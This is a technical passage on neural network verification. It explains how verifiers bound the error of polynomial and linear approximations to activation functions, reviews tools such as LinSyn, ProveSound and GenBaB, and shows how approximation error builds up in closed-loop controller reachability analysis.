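Taking more samples doesn't remove this risk. Suppose that someone evaluates a function at points 0.01 apart and gets zero every time. The function might be

[max(0, x − a + w) − 2max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − w)]/w,

which a ReLU network can compute with three hidden neurons. It is zero except for a spike of height 1 at x = a, which begins at a − w and ends at a + w. If w is 0.005 and a is halfway between two sample points, every sample misses the spike.

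A limit on how fast the residual can change lets us bound it between samples. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. If the residual has Lipschitz constant L and the samples are Δ apart, with one at each end of the interval, every point is within Δ/2 of a sample, so the residual can exceed its largest sampled value by at most LΔ/2. The spike has a slope of 200 and the samples are 0.01 apart, so this margin is 200 × 0.01/2 = 1, which is the spike's height.

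The limit L itself needs a proof. An estimate from the samples could be too low, since the steepest part of the function might lie between them, as it does here.

This approach works well for activation functions because they have a single input. With more inputs, the number of samples quickly becomes impractical. In six dimensions, a grid with 100 points per axis has 10¹² points, and a computer that evaluates a million points per second would need more than 11 days. If each input ranges from −1 to 1, a point can still be about 0.01 from the nearest sample in every coordinate. Halving that distance takes about 64 times as many samples.

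Trapiello and colleagues note that fitting one polynomial to a whole network controller scales poorly with the number of inputs. This is a good reason to fit each neuron separately.

### Bounding the error for sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, are smooth curves, so their residuals are not made of parabolas and the exact method for ReLU does not apply. Kochdumper and colleagues instead sample the residual and use a limit on its slope to bound it between the sample points.

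To find the limit, let m be the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 0.25 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh. Neither function ever decreases, so the slope of the activation is always between 0 and m. The slope of the quadratic is 2a₁x + a₂, a linear function of x, so its smallest and largest values, p and q, are at the ends of the interval. Subtracting one slope from the other shows that the slope of the residual lies between −q and m − p. Its absolute value therefore never exceeds

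M = max(|q|, |m − p|).

If the samples are at most δ/M apart, the residual can change by at most δ between neighbouring samples. The verifier adds δ to the largest sampled residual and subtracts δ from the smallest to get a sound error bound. A margin of δ/2 would be enough, because every point is within half a gap of a sample. Kochdumper and colleagues set δ to 0.001.

Fitting a quadratic to tanh on [−1, 1] by least squares with 10 samples gives approximately 0.819x, since the quadratic and constant terms vanish by symmetry. The slope of the residual lies between −0.819 and 0.181, so M is 0.819 and the samples used to prove the error bound can be at most 0.00122 apart. The proof therefore takes about 1,640 evaluations of tanh, compared with 10 for the fit.

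Another way to approximate tanh is a Taylor expansion, which matches the function's value and first two derivatives at the middle of the interval. Here it gives the line x, which is very accurate near zero but off by as much as 0.238 at the ends. The fitted line spreads its error over the whole interval and is never off by more than about 0.057. Kochdumper and colleagues found in their experiments that regression usually performed better than Taylor expansion for both sigmoid and tanh.

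### Polynomial zonotopes

A bounded error is only useful if the verifier can also send a set through the quadratic. An ordinary zonotope can't represent the result, since squaring its parameters produces terms like α₁² and α₁α₂. A polynomial zonotope allows such terms. It is the set of points

c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · α₂^E₂ᵢ · … · αₚ^Eₚᵢ) Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼHⱼ,

where c is the centre, the vectors Gᵢ and Hⱼ are generators, every exponent E is a non-negative whole number, and every α and β ranges over [−1, 1]. An α can appear in several terms, which is how the set keeps track of dependencies. Each β appears in only one.

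The set of points (α, α²) is part of a parabola. A zonotope that contains this curve must also contain the space between the curve and the line joining its ends, because zonotopes are convex. A polynomial zonotope can represent the curve exactly.

The affine step is the same as for an ordinary zonotope. At the activation step, the verifier substitutes the set's formula into g, which gives another polynomial. Kochdumper and colleagues could compute it exactly, but to save time they enclose some of the terms that involve β. The error interval from the second step then becomes a new β term for each neuron.

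The two-neuron network from the previous section, y = max(0, s) + max(0, d) with s = x1 + x2 and d = x1 − x2, shows what this gains. Its largest output is 2, while zonotopes, linear bounds and star sets gave a bound of 3. Since s and d lie in [−2, 2], the closed formula gives g(z) = (z + 2)²/8, with a residual between −0.5 and 0. Adding the two neurons gives

y = ¼x1² + ¼x2² + x1 + 1 + e1 + e2,

where e1 and e2 are the errors. Each square is at most 1, x1 is at most 1, and the errors are at most 0, so y is at most 2.5.

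The convex relaxation barrier doesn't apply here because the region between two parabolas is not convex, so the bound can fall below 3. At x1 = x2 = 1, where d is 0, the triangle relaxation allows the second neuron to output 1, while the parabola allows only 0.5.

The lower bound does not improve, because Kochdumper and colleagues bound each term separately. A verifier needs limits for every neuron, and finding the exact range of a polynomial zonotope each time would take too long. Terms whose exponents are all even lie in [0, 1], and the others lie in [−1, 1]. For y this gives a lower bound of 0 + 0 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1, the same as for the zonotope, although the lowest value in the set is −0.75.

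Polynomial zonotopes also grow quickly. Squaring a formula with h terms in the αs can add h(h + 1)/2 new ones, so 10 terms can become 65 after one layer and 2,210 after two. To limit this growth, the verifier merges duplicate terms and replaces the least important ones with a simpler enclosure. This replacement is sound but loses some precision. The verifier can also use a linear approximation in some layers, which adds no products.

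### Which approximation works best?

For ReLU, Kochdumper and colleagues found that the closed formula usually gives a tighter output set than regression, even though regression had the narrower error interval in the table above. This can happen because the final bounds also depend on how loosely the verifier bounds the polynomial itself.

An approximation with a smaller error can still give a wider output range. For a single ReLU with an input between −1 and 1, bounding each term separately gives an output range of [−0.5, 1] with the closed formula and [−0.5, 1.07] with the 10-sample fit. The fit has a smaller error but a larger squared term, and bounding that term separately widens the range more than the smaller error narrows it. In the two-neuron network, however, the 10-sample fit gives a slightly better upper bound, 2.44 compared with 2.5 from the closed formula.

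The closed formula becomes far less accurate when one end of the interval is much further from zero than the other. Between −1 and 9 it gives 0.09(x + 1)², and the residual ranges from −0.09 to 1.78. That width of 1.87 is more than twice the zonotope's 0.9, so a straight line is better here.

Every option is sound once the verifier has bounded its error, so the verifier can try several and keep one. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest keeping the one with the smallest error interval. This is a reasonable rule, but the single-ReLU example shows that it doesn't always give the tightest output.

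Kochdumper and colleagues tested their verifier on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using regression in the first two layers and linear approximations in the others. The verifier also split the input set repeatedly, which made it complete. On five combinations of network and property, chosen as a representative sample, it took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds. On one of them, it took 0.31 seconds and was faster than all 13 competing tools. On the other four, the tool nnenum was two to six times as fast. These 2022 results are for small networks, and Kochdumper and colleagues intended the method mainly for closed-loop control.

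Higher-degree polynomials can follow an activation function more closely, but they make the sets grow even faster. In *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) therefore raise the degree only at selected neurons. Their verifier starts with a coarse enclosure and checks whether it overlaps the forbidden region. If it does, the verifier estimates how strongly each neuron affects the output, refines the approximation where it is likely to matter most, and tries again. It stops when the overlap disappears or after a maximum number of attempts.

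As before, the error bound is exact for piecewise linear functions and is otherwise the largest sampled difference plus δ. Ladner and Althoff report that their method was up to a thousand times faster than a naive approach. The method also avoids splitting the input set, which is especially computationally demanding when a verifier must analyse the same network at many time steps.

### Fitting inequalities

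A verifier can also fit the boundary of an enclosure directly. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) look for inequalities q(x, y) ≥ 0 that hold at every point on the graph of an activation function, where x is the neuron's input and y is its output. Each q is a weighted sum of x², y², xy, x, y and 1. Several of these inequalities together enclose the graph.

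Candidates for q come from solving an optimisation problem much like training a classifier. The objective penalises q wherever it fails to be positive at sampled points on the graph or negative at chosen points outside it. Without the outside points, a positive constant would incur no penalty and exclude nothing.

A candidate might still be negative somewhere between the sampled points. Khalife and colleagues therefore keep only candidates for which they can find a sum-of-squares certificate. A sum of squared polynomials is never negative, so rewriting q in terms of such sums proves the inequality everywhere.

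For example, the parabola (x + 1)²/4 never falls below y = ReLU(x). When x < 0, y is 0 and the difference (x + 1)²/4 − y is (x + 1)²/4. When x ≥ 0, y is x and the difference is (x − 1)²/4. Neither can be negative, because both are squares divided by 4, so the bound holds for every x, and the proof uses no samples.

This works directly only for functions made of polynomial pieces, and tanh is not one, so the proof needs a second approximation. Khalife and colleagues divide the range from −20 to 20 into ten intervals. They approximate tanh by a constant on the two outermost intervals and by a polynomial of degree seven on each of the other eight. Each polynomial matches tanh at chosen points, and a standard formula uses the derivatives of tanh to bound the error between them. If the error is at most ε, the graph of tanh lies within a band of height 2ε around the polynomial, so a certificate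 that covers the band also covers tanh. They obtain eight fitted inequalities this way and add a ninth, 1 − y² ≥ 0, which is true because tanh stays between −1 and 1.

To bound a network's output, they apply the nine inequalities to every neuron and search for a weighted combination of them that proves the lowest possible upper limit. They tested this on randomly generated tanh networks, 100 at each of 27 sizes. Replacing the nine inequalities with two general-purpose ones for tanh widened the output intervals by an average of between 38.7% and 94.8%.

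The comparison with other verifiers was less one-sided. The zonotope method in CORA, a toolbox for computing reachable sets, gave intervals between 10.0% and 36.4% wider than the fitted inequalities did. α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimises the slopes of its lines, gave intervals up to 24.5% narrower on some networks with 16 neurons per layer, but up to 26.6% wider on networks with 64. On an aircraft controller from earlier work, with 27 inputs, the fitted inequalities improved on α-CROWN by only about 1.2%. They also took far longer to compute, with an average of 378 seconds per network for the largest random networks, compared with 21.7 for α-CROWN and 0.123 for CORA.

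ReLU needs no fitting in this framework, because three inequalities describe its graph exactly: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(x − y) ≥ 0. The first two imply y(x − y) ≤ 0, so with the third, y(x − y) = 0 and y must be 0 or x. Khalife and colleagues improve their ReLU bounds by relating groups of neurons to each other and tightening the limits on each neuron's input.

Khalife and colleagues account for rounding in the coefficients of their tanh polynomials, but leave floating-point errors in the wider verification process for future work.

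### A fitted model of analog hardware

The function that the verifier approximates is known exactly for digital networks, but not for analog neural networks, which compute with electrical currents, because small manufacturing variations change the weights from one chip to the next. Engineers usually study this effect by simulating many randomly varied circuits.

Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) replaced most of these simulations with a fitted model. Their circuit can set each weight to one of 64 values, and more than 50 manufacturing parameters affect the result. For each value, they used regression to fit a cubic polynomial in the two most influential parameters. A noise term accounts for the remaining variation. The polynomials turn the uncertain weights into polynomial zonotopes, which the verifier can multiply by the set of inputs before carrying the result through the network.

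Reachability analysis of the fitted model is sound, but Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues chose the size of the noise term from simulations, without proving a limit on the residual. The output sets contained between 97.77% and 99.51% of the simulated outputs on average, depending on the network. Some outputs are missed because the analysis only covers values of the two main parameters within three standard deviations of normal. But for normally distributed parameters this excludes at most about 0.5% of circuits, so the fitted model probably causes most of the 2.23% of misses for the worst network.

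The result is therefore a proof about the model and strong statistical evidence about the circuit. It can still be very useful to a designer, partly because the analysis is much faster than simulation. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, simulation took more than 23 hours per input, while the set-based analysis took 3.37 seconds after a 12-minute setup that can be reused for every network built from the same circuit. The analysis also identified designs that are too sensitive to manufacturing variation. A network for diagnosing breast cancer classified 98% of test cases correctly without variation, but its verified accuracy fell to 95% with two standard deviations of variation and to 27% with three.

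Proving an error bound for the circuit simulator by sampling would require a slope limit in every manufacturing parameter. Even with such a limit, a grid with 100 points per axis over 50 parameters would have 10¹⁰⁰ points.

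## Can the bounding rules themselves be learned?

A verifier that uses linear bounds needs a rule for each activation function. The rule takes the limits l and u on a neuron's input and returns two lines that bound the function from below and above between l and u. Experts usually derive these rules by hand and prove them valid for every interval, which can be enough work for a research paper.

Network designers introduce new functions faster than experts can bound them. GELU, which OpenAI's GPT models have used, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Swish multiplies x by sigmoid(x). LSTMs, a type of recurrent network for sequences such as text, multiply the sigmoid of one neuron by the tanh of another, so their bounding rules need planes over two inputs instead of lines over one.

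### Composing known bounds

A verifier can avoid deriving a new rule by breaking the function into parts that it already knows how to bound. The library auto_LiRPA does this for functions it has no rule for. Paulsen and Wang illustrate the result with Swish for x between −1.5 and 5.5. With y = sigmoid(x) and rounded numbers, the steps are:

1. Bound the sigmoid: 0.11x + 0.35 ≤ y ≤ 0.22x + 0.51, with y between about 0.18 and 0.99.
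2. Bound the product. Neither x + 1.5 nor y − 0.18 is negative, so (x + 1.5)(y − 0.18) ≥ 0, which rearranges to xy ≥ 0.18x − 1.5y + 0.27. Similarly, (x + 1.5)(0.99 − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ 0.99x − 1.5y + 1.485.
3. Replace y with its lines. This gives −0.15x − 0.495 ≤ xy ≤ 0.825x + 0.96.

The upper line is good but the lower line is poor, since at x = 5.5 it is −1.32 while Swish is 5.48. The third step lets the sigmoid be as high as 1.72 there, although a sigmoid never exceeds 1. The composition has partly lost the information that y depends on x.

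Bounding Swish as a whole avoids this loss. The best upper line, about 0.822x + 0.959, joins the two ends of the curve and is almost the same as before. The lower line that leaves the least area between itself and the curve is about 1.063x − 0.370 and touches Swish near x = 1.66 and at x = 5.5. The area between the two lines falls from 23.8 to 5.9.

### LinSyn

LinSyn, the tool that Paulsen and Wang built, searches for such lines automatically, using only the function's definition. It follows the pattern of fitting first and then bounding the error:

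1. Propose a line. LinSyn evaluates the function at evenly spaced points. For an upper bound, a linear program finds the line with the least area beneath it that is on or above every sampled point.
2. Estimate the offset. A local minimiser called L-BFGS-B looks for the point where the line is furthest on the wrong side of the function, and LinSyn moves the line by that distance plus a small margin.
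3. Check the result. The solver dReal tries to prove that the moved line is valid on the whole interval.

For the lower bound on Swish, eight samples spaced 1 apart give the line 1.0628x − 0.3679. The line is on or below Swish at all eight samples but rises about 0.0016 above it near x = 1.66, between two of them. The second step finds this violation and lowers the line.

A local minimiser can miss the worst point, so the second step is not a proof. In practice, activation functions have few local minima, and the estimate is usually within 10⁻⁸ of the true value. A good estimate matters because every failed check adds time.

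dReal is an SMT solver that can handle functions such as exponentials. LinSyn asks it to find an input where the line fails to clear the function by more than a tiny amount δ, which Paulsen and Wang set to 10⁻⁷. dReal splits the interval into smaller and smaller pieces and bounds the gap on each, which is branch and bound applied to one function instead of a whole network. It gives one of two answers:

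- "Unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists. This proves that the line is valid.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that dReal has reached a very small piece that it can't rule out. The line may be invalid there, or it may be valid but too close to the function for dReal to tell.

LinSyn accepts only the first answer. If it gets the second, it moves the line another 10⁻⁶ away and checks again. This can leave the bound about one millionth looser than necessary, which hardly matters.

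The process typically takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of lines, but LinSyn repeats it for every neuron on every input set, and the MNIST networks in the experiments had 2,608 neurons each. For an LSTM that used a less common sigmoid-like function called log-log, LinSyn certified 82% of inputs as robust in 2,859 seconds, while the version of auto_LiRPA available at the time certified 16% in 1,072 seconds. Across the experiments, LinSyn's final output intervals were often two to five times narrower.

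### Learning a rule in advance

LinSyn solves a new problem for each interval. In *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification*, Paulsen and Wang (2022) instead learn a single rule that covers every interval between −10 and 10. Verifiers can then apply the rule without calling a solver.

Their method divides the possible pairs (l, u) into square cells with sides of 0.25 and gives each cell one of two templates. The first template uses the line joining the ends of the curve. The second uses a tangent to the curve at a point t predicted by a learned model. The model is either a linear regression, t = c₁l + c₂u + c₃, or a neural network with 50 hidden neurons, whichever has the lower average error.

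The method makes training examples by sampling intervals from the cell and finding a good line for each with the same kind of linear program that LinSyn uses. It then looks for the point where the curve has the same slope as the line, and discards the example if the tangent there does not closely match the line.

Predicting the tangent point t has two advantages over predicting the line's slope and height directly. A tangent always touches the curve, so it starts out tight, and the relationship between the interval and t is close to linear. For example, where the curve bends upwards, the lower-bound tangent that leaves the least area between itself and the curve touches at the midpoint, (l + u)/2, which a linear regression can represent exactly. The slope at that point is usually not linear in l and u.

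A small error in t can still make the line invalid. For Swish between −1.5 and 5.5, the best lower line touches the curve near t = 1.66. If the model predicted 1.7, the tangent would be about 0.017 above the curve at x = 5.5.

The last step therefore bounds the largest violation anywhere in the cell. For an upper bound with slope a(l, u) and intercept b(l, u), the violation is

Δ(l, u, x) = σ(x) − a(l, u)x − b(l, u).

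The global optimiser IbexOpt computes a proven upper bound on Δ over all l, u and x allowed in the cell. Raising the line by this amount makes the rule sound throughout the cell, however badly the model predicts. But every interval in the cell gets the same shift, so one bad prediction loosens the bounds for all of them, which is one reason to keep the cells small.

### Checking once or checking every time

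The two methods use similar lines, but LinSyn proves that one line is valid for one interval, so l and u are fixed and only x varies. The learned rule needs a proof in which l, u and x all vary. This proof takes much longer, but every later verification can reuse it.

This proof takes most of the processor time needed to prepare the learned rule. The Swish rule took about 6.3 hours, of which 5.8 went to bounding violations. The GELU rule took about 13.3 hours, but the work divides easily among processors, so an eight-core machine would need less than two hours.

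Both papers test Swish and GELU on networks of the same design, with the same allowed pixel changes, and report identical results for auto_LiRPA. The table gives the share of images certified and the total time for each network.

| Network | auto_LiRPA | LinSyn | Rule learned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34% (15 s) | 76% (796 s) | 74% (195 s) |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% (359 s) | 72% (814 s) | 70% (289 s) |
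| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3% (69 s) | 35% (1,077 s) | 35% (300 s) |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% (1,217 s) | 31% (1,163 s) | 29% (419 s) |

Both methods certified far more images than composed bounds did, so bounding the function as a whole accounts for most of the improvement. The learned rule certified at most two percentage points fewer images than LinSyn and was about three to four times as fast, even though only LinSyn ran in parallel. That comparison excludes the time needed to prepare the learned rule, so the rule saves time overall only if people use it often enough.

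Tighter bounds don't always produce more proofs. On a CIFAR-10 network with the LiSHT activation, x·tanh(x), the output set computed with the learned rule was 9% of the size of auto_LiRPA's, but neither method certified any images.

The learned rules cover functions of one input, and a rule learned in advance is also harder to extend to functions with several. For the products inside LSTMs, the proof would have to cover six variables (two lower limits, two upper limits and two inputs) instead of the three for a function of one input. LinSyn needs to search over only the two inputs.

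### Checking rules for networks of any size

A rule written as a formula can be valid for every interval without the intervals being divided into cells, but someone has to prove that it is valid. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, which automates this proof.

The rule for ReLU gives an idea of what such a proof involves. To check the upper line for an undecided neuron, a solver can look for numbers l, u and x with l < 0 < u and l ≤ x ≤ u such that

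max(0, x) > u(x − l)/(u − l).

No such numbers exist, which proves the line for every interval at once, because l and u are variables in the question.

The complete set of rules is harder to check because it must be sound for any network. A verifier such as DeepPoly also has a rule for affine steps, which uses back-substitution and may refer to neurons many layers away. Encoding a whole network in the solver query is also impractical, since 10,000 neurons could have around 100 million connections.

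ProveSound checks a bounding rule's soundness on a "symbolic DNN", a small piece of network with unknown values that represents every part of a network to which the rule could apply. If each rule is sound on this piece, applying the rules in sequence is sound too. According to Singh and colleagues, the method covers networks with any number of layers, each with millions of parameters.

The user writes the rules in ConstraintFlow, a small language made for this purpose. ProveSound therefore checks a verifier's mathematics, not the large programs that implement it, so a programmer could still make a mistake when turning a proved rule into code.

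### Rules written by language models

If a program can check rules, they can come from an unreliable source. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, had large language models write rules in ConstraintFlow. The model receives a description of the activation function, ConstraintFlow's grammar and two example rules, and proposes several candidates. A separate step finds and repairs syntax errors, and then ProveSound either proves a candidate sound or returns a counterexample.

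If no candidate is sound, the system scores each one by how far true outputs fall outside its bounds, so a sound rule would score zero. It then returns the best candidate to the model with its score and counterexamples, and prompts the model for a better one.

One of the functions tested was HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and x/6 + ½ in between. For intervals that extend past both bends, one candidate rule used the line joining the ends of the curve as both the lower and the upper bound. Between −4 and 4 this line is x/8 + ½. At x = 3 it gives 0.875 but the true value is 1, so the upper bound is too low by 0.125. The cost function weights such violations by how steep the function is nearby and takes the largest result, which is 0.0142 for this interval. A valid pair for the same interval is (x + 3)/7 as the lower bound and (x + 4)/7 as the upper bound.

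Gu and colleagues prove that the search reaches a sound rule if every round lowers the cost by at least a fixed amount, which they set to 0.0001. Starting from a cost of 0.0230, the highest over three such intervals, the search would take at most 230 rounds. But a language model isn't guaranteed to keep making progress, so the search can run out of attempts and fail.

GPT-5 wrote a sound rule for HardSigmoid without needing counterexamples, while weaker models needed several rounds of feedback. When Gu and colleagues removed the cost function from the system, Llama 4 Maverick mostly produced well-formed but unsound rules, which suggests that the feedback helps weaker models. For ReLU and HardTanh, the generated rules were mathematically identical to the handwritten ones, so they certified exactly as many images. This shows that the system can recover known rules, but not that it can improve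 on them.

The guarantee is weaker for smooth functions. ProveSound's solver can't handle the exponentials in GELU, ELU and the sigmoid, so Gu and colleagues checked the rules for those functions by hand.

The published description of the GELU rule contains an error that such a check should catch. It assumes that GELU never decreases, so it takes the outputs at l and u as the neuron's lower and upper limits. But GELU dips to about −0.17 near x = −0.75. For inputs between −2 and 0, the described limits are −0.046 and 0, which exclude the outputs below −0.046. The lines in the rule are valid, but a proof that relies on these limits could be false. Unless the implementation computes the limits differently, the GELU results, such as 94% of images certified on one MNIST network, are not guarantees. The error would be easy to fix by using GELU's true minimum as the lower limit whenever the interval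 contains the point where it occurs.

The cost function also measures only soundness, so a very loose rule can score as well as a tight one. GPT-5's rule for the sigmoid uses the constants 0 and 1 as its lower and upper bounds whenever the interval contains zero. These bounds are sound but give the verifier almost no information about how the output depends on the input.

### When hand-derived lines are better

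The sigmoid bends upwards below zero and downwards above it, and a person can use this shape to find the tightest lines exactly. For an interval that crosses zero, the upper line with the least area beneath it is one of three lines:

- the tangent at the midpoint, if it stays above the curve
- otherwise, the line from the left end that just touches the curve further along
- the line joining both ends, if that touching point would lie beyond the interval

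The lower line follows by symmetry. A single argument covers every interval, and the same reasoning applies to tanh.

Between −1 and 1, this gives the lines 0.236x + 0.495 and 0.236x + 0.505, which are about 0.009 apart. The language model's lines are 1 apart. Its rule also keeps the limits 0.269 and 0.731 on the neuron's output, but even those are about 50 times as far apart as the hand-derived lines.

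Automation gains little where good bounds already exist. Paulsen and Wang compared LinSyn on an LSTM with the usual sigmoid and tanh against POPQORN, a tool designed for such networks. LinSyn certified 90% of inputs and POPQORN 93%, in broadly similar times. The composed bounds in auto_LiRPA also certified 93%, and took only 37 seconds. Composition works well here because the two factors in each product come from separate neurons, so bounding them separately loses little information about how they depend on each other, unlike in Swish, where both factors come from the same x.

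Hand-derived lines can be loose, though. Paulsen and Wang cite later work that nearly tripled the precision of the best existing bounds for sigmoid and tanh just by choosing better lines.

### Splitting functions other than ReLU

A verifier can also split intervals into shorter ones and apply its existing rules to each. Smooth functions lack the natural splitting point that ReLU has at zero. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a method that decides where to split them.

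GenBaB chooses the splitting point that leaves the smallest total area between the lower and upper lines on the two parts. Without splitting, the tightest lines for Swish between −1.5 and 5.5 leave an area of 5.9. Splitting at the middle of the interval, x = 2, reduces this to about 2.3, but splitting near x = 0.5 reduces it to about 0.8. The point near 0.5 is better because it separates the strongly curved part of Swish from the almost straight part.

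Finding the best point at which to split every neuron during verification would take too long, so GenBaB computes good points in advance for a grid of possible limits and stores them in a table. When it splits a neuron, it uses the entry for the closest pair of limits. It chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would improve the final bound, reusing linear bounds it has already computed.

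This table needs no proof of soundness, unlike a learned bounding rule. The two parts cover the whole interval wherever the split falls, so a bad entry wastes time but can't cause a false proof. A verifier can use learned or approximate methods for decisions such as where to split an interval, as long as the bounds on each part are sound.

On a network with four layers of 100 neurons and sine activations, GenBaB raised the share of problems verified from 4% to 60%. It used existing methods to bound each part, so the gain came from splitting rather than from new bounding rules. GenBaB also handles functions with several inputs, including the multiplications in LSTMs and vision transformers. Shi and colleagues found that it helps most with strongly nonlinear functions, where a single pair of lines fits worst.

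Better lines and better splits can work together, since a better rule tightens the bounds on every neuron without creating any new parts.

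## How do approximations behave when the network controls a system over time?

The error bounds so far cover a single evaluation of a network. A controller runs repeatedly, and each output affects the network's next input, so any looseness in one enclosure adds uncertainty to the next. Over many steps, this looseness can decay or grow without limit. The outcome depends largely on whether the verifier tracks which control output belongs to which state.

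### One step of the loop

A closed loop consists of a network and the system that it controls. The system's state x might contain the position and speed of a vehicle. It changes according to a differential equation,

ẋ = f(x, u, w),

where ẋ is the rate of change of x, u is the control input and w is a disturbance such as wind. The network reads the state at regular intervals, computes u, and holds it constant until the next reading.

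The reachable set contains every state that the system can be in, starting from a given set of initial states. Engineers usually want to prove that it avoids unsafe states, or that the system arrives in a set of goal states. No algorithm can decide such questions for every nonlinear system, as Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) note in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*. Verifiers therefore compute an enclosure, repeating four steps:

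1. Enclose the network's outputs on the current set of states.
2. Combine these outputs with the states.
3. Advance the differential equation until the next reading, enclosing the states along the way as well as those at the end.
4. Start again from the final set.

The third step has to cover the states between two readings because a vehicle could enter and leave an unsafe region in that time. A set that covers all the states over a short period is called a flowpipe.

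### Forgetting which output belongs to which state

Suppose x is a vehicle's offset from the centre of its lane, and each control step changes x by u, so the next state is x + u. The controller outputs −0.4x when x is positive and −0.6x when x is negative. (A network with two ReLU neurons can compute this as 0.6 max(0, −x) − 0.4 max(0, x).) The next state is 0.6x or 0.4x respectively, so the vehicle always moves towards the centre.

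Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, and the control output's exact range is −0.4 to 0.6. If the verifier stores the state and the output as two separate intervals, adding them puts the next state between −1.4 and 1.6. The upper end adds the output 0.6 to the state 1, but the controller outputs 0.6 only when the state is −1.

Fitting a line avoids this. The line through the controller's outputs at −1 and 1 is −0.5x + 0.1. The controller's output is never above this line and at most 0.1 below it, so it equals −0.5x + e for some e between 0 and 0.1. The next state is x − 0.5x + e = 0.5x + e, which lies between −0.5 and 0.6.

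The table continues both calculations, keeping the slope of −0.5 and recomputing the limits on e at every step.

| Steps | True set | Line plus error | Separate intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 to 0.6 | −0.5 to 0.6 | −1.4 to 1.6 |
| 2 | −0.16 to 0.36 | −0.25 to 0.36 | −2.04 to 2.44 |
| 3 | −0.064 to 0.216 | −0.125 to 0.216 | −3.02 to 3.66 |
| 10 | −0.0001 to 0.006 | −0.001 to 0.006 | −49 to 60 |

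Both enclosures are sound, but separate intervals make a vehicle that settles in its lane look as if it might end up 60 units away. A better verifier for the network alone wouldn't help, because the output range was already exact.

With several state variables, the verifier can also lose the relationships among the states themselves. If the dynamics rotate an upright square by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest upright box around the result is √2 times as wide as the square. This enlargement is called the wrapping effect, and it compounds if the verifier boxes the set after every step. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

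Dutta and colleagues found that these losses build up quickly on TORA, a benchmark in which a motor turns a weight to steady a moving cart. The system has four state variables, each of which started in an interval only 0.01 wide, and the controller had 300 neurons. A tool that passed only the network's output range to the dynamics had to stop after two control steps because the enclosure had grown so much. With a polynomial approximation of the controller, the analysis got past 20 steps.

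### Fitting one polynomial to the whole controller

That approximation came from an extension of Sherlock, a tool that computes the output ranges of networks. At each control step, the extension samples states from the current set, runs the network on them, and fits a polynomial to the outputs by least squares. It penalizes large coefficients because they make the error harder to bound. In the ten main tests, the polynomial had degree 2.

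The residual between a network and a polynomial is difficult to bound directly, even for tiny networks. Dutta and colleagues do it in two parts:

1. They divide the set of states into boxes and replace the polynomial with a linear function on each. Interval arithmetic proves a limit on the difference.
2. They find the largest and smallest differences between the network and these linear functions by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here they record which neurons are active and which box contains the state.

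If the linear functions are within 0.01 of the polynomial and the network is within 0.02 of the linear functions, the network is within 0.03 of the polynomial.

For TORA with each initial interval 0.1 wide, the fitted polynomial was

0.62 + 1.01x₀ + 0.54x₁ − 0.69x₂ − 2.1x₃,

plus quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001. The proven error was at most 0.0178 in either direction. The polynomial varies by about 0.43 over the set, while the error interval is only about 0.036 wide, so the verifier keeps most of the connection between state and output.

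The method took between 6.5 and 57.4 seconds on nine of the ten systems and 1,081 seconds on the tenth, a model of a car. Passing on only the output ranges didn't work on any of the ten. Fitting the linear functions took at most 2.7% of the time, and solving for the difference between them and the network took up to 93%.

Dutta and colleagues point out that a large initial set either leaves a large error or needs a polynomial of higher degree. The enclosure can also grow uncontrollably if nearby trajectories move apart before they converge. Splitting the set of states into smaller sets could help, but this takes a lot of computation for large models. Dutta and colleagues also tried the method on a quadrotor with 17 state variables, but from an initial box no more than 0.01 wide.

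### Bernstein polynomials

ReachNN also approximates the whole controller, but it gets the coefficients from a formula. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe its approximation in *Verification in the Loop*, where they use it to train controllers that they can verify. For a controller κ with one input between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σₐ κ(a/d) · C(d, a) · xᵃ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵃ,

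where a runs from 0 to d and C(d, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from d. The formula evaluates the controller at d + 1 evenly spaced points and blends the outputs. It involves no minimisation, so the approximation uses samples but is not a fit in the least-squares sense.

After the input is rescaled, the degree-2 approximation of the lane controller is 0.05x² − 0.5x + 0.05. The controller is never above this curve and at most 0.05 below it, so the error interval is half as wide as the line's. The next state lies between −0.45 and 0.6, a slightly tighter range than before.

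Huang, Fan and colleagues give a bound on the error in *POLAR*, for functions of one input. Divide an interval of width W into m equal cells, measure the error at the midpoint of each cell, and take

ε = (largest measured error) + L·W/m,

where L is a limit on the slope of the function. The margin works because a Bernstein polynomial is never steeper than the function it approximates. The residual's slope is therefore at most 2L, and no point is further than W/(2m) from a midpoint. For the lane controller with 100 cells, the largest measured error is 0.049 and the margin is 0.6 × 2/100 = 0.012, so ε is 0.061. The true maximum is 0.05.

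Wang and colleagues explain that ReachNN adds the interval from −ε to ε to the polynomial and treats the error as an outside disturbance. The guarantee holds as long as L is a proven limit for the whole network.

For a controller with several inputs, the formula needs the controller's outputs at every point on a grid of inputs. With degree 2 in every input, the grid has 9 points for two state variables and 531,441 for twelve. According to Huang and colleagues, methods that approximate the whole controller by sampling do not scale beyond a few inputs.

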